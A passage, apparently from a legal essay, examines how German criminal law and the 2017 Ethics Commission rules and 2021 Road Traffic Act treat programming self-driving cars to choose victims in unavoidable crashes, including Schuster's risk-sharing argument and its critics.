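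Hilgendorf and Wörner recommend the same program for the case of the five young people and the mother and child, and neither would punish the programmer for it. But Wörner thinks the programmer acts lawfully, while Hilgendorf considers the five deaths wrongs that the people in the car's path do not have to tolerate.

### What may the victims do?

Hilgendorf says that people endangered by the car may get out of the way or fight back. He adds in a footnote that they usually cannot rely on self-defence under section 32, because no human being is attacking them, and refers them to section 34 instead. Section 34 allows someone to damage the car to save his own life, but not to stop it in a way that would kill the people inside, since one life does not substantially outweigh another.

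Mitsch works through such a case, in which a self-driving car is heading for an unconscious man on a main road and could avoid him only by killing pedestrians on the left or right. A lorry driver turning in from a side street sees what is about to happen, accelerates and crushes the car. The man survives and the car's occupants die. The lorry driver has killed them intentionally, and Mitsch thinks only section 32 could justify the killings, as defence of another person.

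Section 32 requires a present attack by a human being. Because the car steers itself, the only human act is starting the journey, which is already over. Some writers, among them Engländer and Erb, count an attack as present if its effect is still to come. But Erb requires a close connection in time and place with the attacker's conduct, unless the attacker can still influence events. An occupant who could brake at any moment might fall under this exception. Even then, Mitsch argues, his failure to brake would not be unlawful, since people buy these cars so that they can read or sleep on the way, and nobody expects a taxi passenger to grab the wheel. Sander and Hollering, by contrast, seem to treat the car's manoeuvre as a present unlawful attack, which a victim with enough time to react may resist.

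The programmer could count as an attacker, but this would not help the lorry driver, because self-defence permits force only against the attacker, and the programmer is not in the car.

Mitsch concludes that self-driving cars make the legal position of potential victims considerably worse. A careless human driver counts as an attacker, so the victim may defend himself. Even against a careful driver, the victim has the wider powers of defensive necessity, because the driver controls the danger. The occupants of a self-driving car don't control the danger, so the victim may do no more to them than to any bystander. Joerden's father can still use force against the car under section 228 of the Civil Code, as long as he does not kill the people inside.

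The disadvantage continues after the crash. A driver who has hit someone through his own fault must try to save the victim's life, and may be guilty of killing by omission if he deliberately leaves the victim to die. The occupants of a self-driving car have only everyone's duty to help in an accident, and breaking it is a much less serious offence.

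## May the car be programmed to kill fewer people?

Joerden, Wörner and Hilgendorf would all have the car stay in its lane and kill the five young people instead of the mother and her child, though for different reasons. They also agree that nobody may weigh lives against each other. In *The Trolley Problem Reloaded*, Hörnle and Wohlers (2018) wanted to open this principle to discussion.

### The case for reopening the question

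Wörner notes that most participants want to keep the principles behind the switchman case, while Hörnle and Wohlers argue from different ones. Hörnle and Wohlers call for a critical discussion of the consequentialist approaches common in Anglo-American law. The lawyers who answered or cited their article take up single points, and none sets out the exact rule that the two would give the car. They don't say whether the rule would let the car swerve into people who were safe until then, or whom the car should spare if its passengers would otherwise die.

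We know more about how they judge a human driver. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) reports in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by algorithm?") that they would grant him the supra-legal excuse. In her example, the driver avoids a child on the road by steering at an adult on the pavement, so he saves no more people than he kills. She believes that most writers refuse the excuse to anyone who steers at an uninvolved person, and cites Engländer and Hilgendorf. Wörner says that most writers would grant it, at least where the driver kills two people to save five. This disagreement matters little for the programmer, who could not claim the excuse anyway.

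Mitsch cites Hörnle and Wohlers for several points about the programmer. They accept that there is no present danger while the programmer is at work, and they favour permitted risk as a defence. They consider Sander and Hollering's warning against hasty approval too pessimistic. Like Erb, they doubt that a computer can judge how far each person is responsible for an emergency. They do not see the passengers as attackers because, they write, the person in the bus has decided nothing and the responsible programmer is far away.

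### Can public opinion decide?

Hörnle and Wohlers also draw on public opinion, including audience votes on Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*. In the play, an air force pilot shoots down a hijacked airliner before it can crash into a full football stadium, and the audience decides whether he is guilty. When a film version was broadcast in October 2016, 86.9% of those who voted wanted to acquit him.

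The vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because the audience could choose only between guilty and not guilty. Someone who thought that the pilot had done wrong but deserved to be excused would also have voted to acquit. The programmer has no excuse, so the vote would support his case only if it showed that the public regarded the killing itself as right.

Most participants in the Moral Machine, an online survey by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted a self-driving car to spare the larger group, but most also wanted it to save children at the expense of older people. Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that human dignity forbids favouring the young in this way. She compares it with voting, where an 18-year-old and an 88-year-old each have one vote, even though the 18-year-old will live with political decisions for much longer. Anyone who relies on surveys to justify saving the larger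 group therefore has to explain why surveys do not also justify saving children over older people.

Wörner complains that Hörnle and Wohlers accuse others of blocking the discussion but do not address the weighty counterarguments themselves. She doubts that lawyers should use individual cases and opinion polls to settle whether lives can be counted, and warns that permission to sacrifice bystanders would lead to further problems that would be hard to contain.

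Her doubts about polls are justified, but she does not refute the call for a discussion. She takes the ban on weighing lives as given and leaves any challenge to it for future work. She writes that anyone unhappy with her result must answer the fundamental questions afresh, as Hörnle and Wohlers wanted lawyers to do.

### Hörnle's later view

In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, Hörnle (2024) describes a driver who can stay on course and kill two people, or swerve and kill one person on the pavement. If he swerved, he would risk punishment under German law, which strongly favours remaining passive. For the programmer, she writes, this difference between acting and remaining passive "dissolves completely", because he simply chooses between two options. She leaves open whether the legal result changes as well.

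She is right to be cautious. Even if the programmer may choose freely between two equal prohibitions, as Weigend thinks, basing that choice on the number of people killed still needs a justification.

Hörnle more firmly rejects a program that always protects the passengers, because the programmer cannot claim the excuse available to a driver who saves himself or his family. Wörner also rejects such a program, adding that anyone who chooses a self-driving car accepts that it will not kill bystanders to save him. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to prefer one, since von Ungern-Sternberg cites studies in which people approved of cars that prioritized other people's safety but would rather buy one that prioritized their own.

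### Would everyone benefit from sparing the larger group?

In his 2016 talk, Schuster argued that, at the time the programmer writes the code, every member of society is better off if cars give preference to larger groups. The argument has a philosophical background in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* ("Self-driving cars and trolley problems", 2015), in which Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin discussed a program that weighs the potential victims of an unavoidable accident against each other.

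The five young people, the mother and her child can serve as an example. Suppose that each of the seven is equally likely to end up in any of the seven positions. If the car goes straight, five of them die, so each person's risk of death is 5/7, or about 71%. If the car swerves, two die, and the risk is 2/7, or about 29%. If it tosses a coin, the risk is halfway between the two:

½ × 5/7 + ½ × 2/7 = ½

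Even a lottery that favoured the larger group, with a 5/7 chance of swerving, would leave each person with a 20/49 risk of dying, or about 41%. All seven would therefore choose the program that always swerves. The chance of being in such a crash is tiny, but it is the same under every program, so it does not affect the comparison.

In Schuster's argument, each person compares only his own chances under one program with his chances under another. This gives the argument an advantage over adding up lives, because nobody has to accept that five people are worth more than two.

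But the risks may not be equally shared. Suppose that one of the seven usually walks alone, and would be on the pavement in three out of four such crashes. His risk of being killed is 25% if the car goes straight and 75% if it swerves, so the swerving program triples his risk, while the average risk for the other six falls from about 79% to 21%. In general, a person gains from the swerving program only if he is more likely than not to be in the larger group. The number of deaths per crash still falls from five to two, but relying on that total means adding up lives again. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns more generally that a system that reduces the number of crashes may still shift harm from people in cars to more vulnerable road users.

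Schuster has since replied to a related worry by arguing that the programmer reduces the risk that people already accept on the roads. He compares this to a seat belt, which is beneficial overall even though it may harm its wearer in about one accident in a hundred. But a self-driving car that never swerved into bystanders would give the lone pedestrian most of this reduction in risk. To show that the swerving program is good for him, Schuster would have to compare it with that car, not with a human driver. Schuster also rejects programs that favour the young over the old or women over men. People who usually walk alone are harder to identify as a group, but the swerving program would also make them bear extra risk for the benefit of others.

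A further difficulty is that a rule can be unacceptable even if everyone shares the risk equally and the rule lowers it. Suppose six people know that five of them will die without a transplant and that the sixth will be healthy, but not who the healthy one will be. Letting doctors kill him for his organs would lower each person's risk of death from 5/6 to 1/6, but nobody in the debate would accept this rule.

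Schuster answers that the programming is also meant to benefit the person it later kills, whereas the organ donor is only a means to save others. But before anyone fell ill, the donor stood to benefit from the transplant rule too. A better distinction is that the doctors need the donor's body, whereas the car would save the five young people even if the pavement were empty. This does not explain the switchman case, however, because the official does not need the workers' bodies either and still may not divert the wagon. To clear the programmer but not the official, Schuster must also rely on the programmer not knowing who the victims will be.

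Ivó Coca-Vila, a criminal lawyer, rejects the whole approach in a 2018 article. He argues that if the law treats people as free agents with rights and responsibilities, a benefit to society does not justify harming someone who has a right to be left alone. He draws on an old principle of private law that people must generally bear the accidental harm that happens to them. On this view, the five young people may not pass their misfortune on to the mother and child.

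Schuster's point that nobody has a secured position at the time of programming does not fully answer this, because the program still selects people by where they are. His calculation shows that people might have good reason to agree to the swerving program, but not that they have agreed, and someone who walks alone might well refuse.

### When everyone is already in the car's path

The objection that the car sacrifices someone who was safe does not apply if everyone was already in danger. In 1915, the jurist Josef Kohler described a driver who can no longer stop but can still steer, and who will kill somebody whether he goes straight, left or right. Kohler wrote that a court should "certainly not" punish the driver for killing one person if someone else would otherwise have died.

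Engländer brought the case into the debate about self-driving cars. In Wörner's version, the car is heading for a group and can avoid some of its members but not all. She thinks the programmer has a duty to each member to make the car avoid them as far as possible, but she does not conclude that he may choose a victim. German lawyers call people who share a deadly danger, such as mountaineers hanging from one rope, a *Gefahrgemeinschaft* (community of danger). On the prevailing view, killing some of them to save the rest is unlawful because the rescuer has to select who will die. Wörner agrees in principle, and sees a possible exception only for a program designed to avoid everyone, even if it sometimes fails.

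Hilgendorf, by contrast, requires the car to hit as few people as possible. In his case of the three children, going straight would kill all three, while steering left would hit only the child on the left. Steering left is therefore better for two children and worse for none, so a programmer can rule out going straight without weighing any lives. Choosing between left and right is harder. A right turn would hit two children, and if the child on the left would survive it, turning left harms that child to spare the other two. Hilgendorf then has to count lives to choose between the turns.

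Coca-Vila agrees that everyone in such a group has an equal claim. If a car is heading for pedestrians on the road and cannot brake, those it would miss by going straight have no better right to be spared than those it would hit. He is more doubtful about a driver who loses control on a motorway and changes lanes, since people can tell from the lanes what course to expect. This suggests an answer to Schuster's question about the bend, where people would expect the car to follow the lane.

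But Coca-Vila does not favour the larger group even when claims are equal. If a car must hit either two pedestrians or a motorcyclist, and neither side has a better claim, he sees no reason why the motorcyclist should enter a lottery with worse odds. Schuster's calculation gives such a reason, and it is more persuasive here than in the case of the mother and child, because nobody has to give up a place of safety.

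### The official rules

The Ethics Commission, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, addressed these questions in its report of June 2017. Hilgendorf led its working group on unavoidable harm. The report's ninth rule forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or sex. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Finally, it forbids people who help create the risks of mobility from sacrificing those who are not involved.

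The members could not agree on one explanation for this rule. In a passage that comes close to Schuster's argument, the commission reasons that a program that reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure" is also in the interest of those it later kills, as long as nobody can identify them beforehand. In the next paragraph, it declines to conclude that the car may sacrifice one person to save several. Where several people are already in immediate danger, as in Kohler's case, the commission thought that keeping the number of victims low might be permissible, though its experts disagreed about this too. The condition that everyone benefits equally is important, and a program could fail to meet it, as the example of the person who usually walks alone shows.

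In 2021, parliament turned some of the commission's rules into law. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system and sets conditions for it.

| Question | Ethics Commission, rule 9 (2017) | Section 1e, as enacted in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and other personal features | Forbids any distinction | Forbids weighting human lives by personal characteristics |
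| Offsetting victims against each other | Forbids it | Contains no express rule |
| Reducing the number of injuries | May be justifiable as general programming | Requires a system designed to avoid and reduce harm, but no express duty to save the larger number |
| Uninvolved people | Forbids those who create mobility risks to sacrifice them | Contains no express rule |

Kirchmair points out that the Act contains neither a general ban on offsetting lives nor a duty to protect as many people as possible. He suspects that parliament left both out because the commission had been so divided. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic, so the wording of section 1e does not rule out programming a car to swerve into the smaller group. But the section does not justify the killing, since it sets requirements for the vehicle. A manufacturer who relied on the lack of a prohibition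 could still face a charge of intentional killing.

The government did regulate one conflict, between a car's occupants and other people, in a 2022 decree. A Mercedes representative had announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Under the decree, if a car can save its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it must not give protecting those people a lower priority than protecting the occupants. This rules out a general priority for occupants, but it does not require the car to sacrifice them.

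Age and sex affect who survives a crash, which complicates the ban on personal characteristics. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites an estimate that a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the same collision. Writing before the Act, she argued that a car may use such facts to predict injuries, but not to value one life above another. A car programmed this way would often steer towards younger people, because they are more likely to survive. Section 1e does not expressly say whether a car may use age to predict injuries.

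Kirchmair wants the law to settle more of these questions because Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life. He thinks Article 2 at least allows a program that saves the larger number, whereas most lawyers read the German guarantee of dignity as forbidding one. In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, a 2025 book with Norbert Paulo, he argues that regulators should consider both moral theory and public opinion. Kirchmair and Paulo consider it permissible to redirect a car to avoid greater harm, but not to steer a small occupied car into its path as an obstacle.

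Hölzer, who reviewed the book in December 2025, objects that philosophers have never found a widely accepted explanation for such a distinction. Judith Jarvis Thomson, the American philosopher who made the underlying trolley cases famous, later gave up the view that a bystander may redirect the trolley. Hölzer also thinks that Paulo and Kirchmair expect too much of the technology, and would make braking, not swerving, the default in a crash. In the case of the five young people, this default leads to the program that Joerden and Wörner recommend, without having to decide whether the programmer acts or omits.
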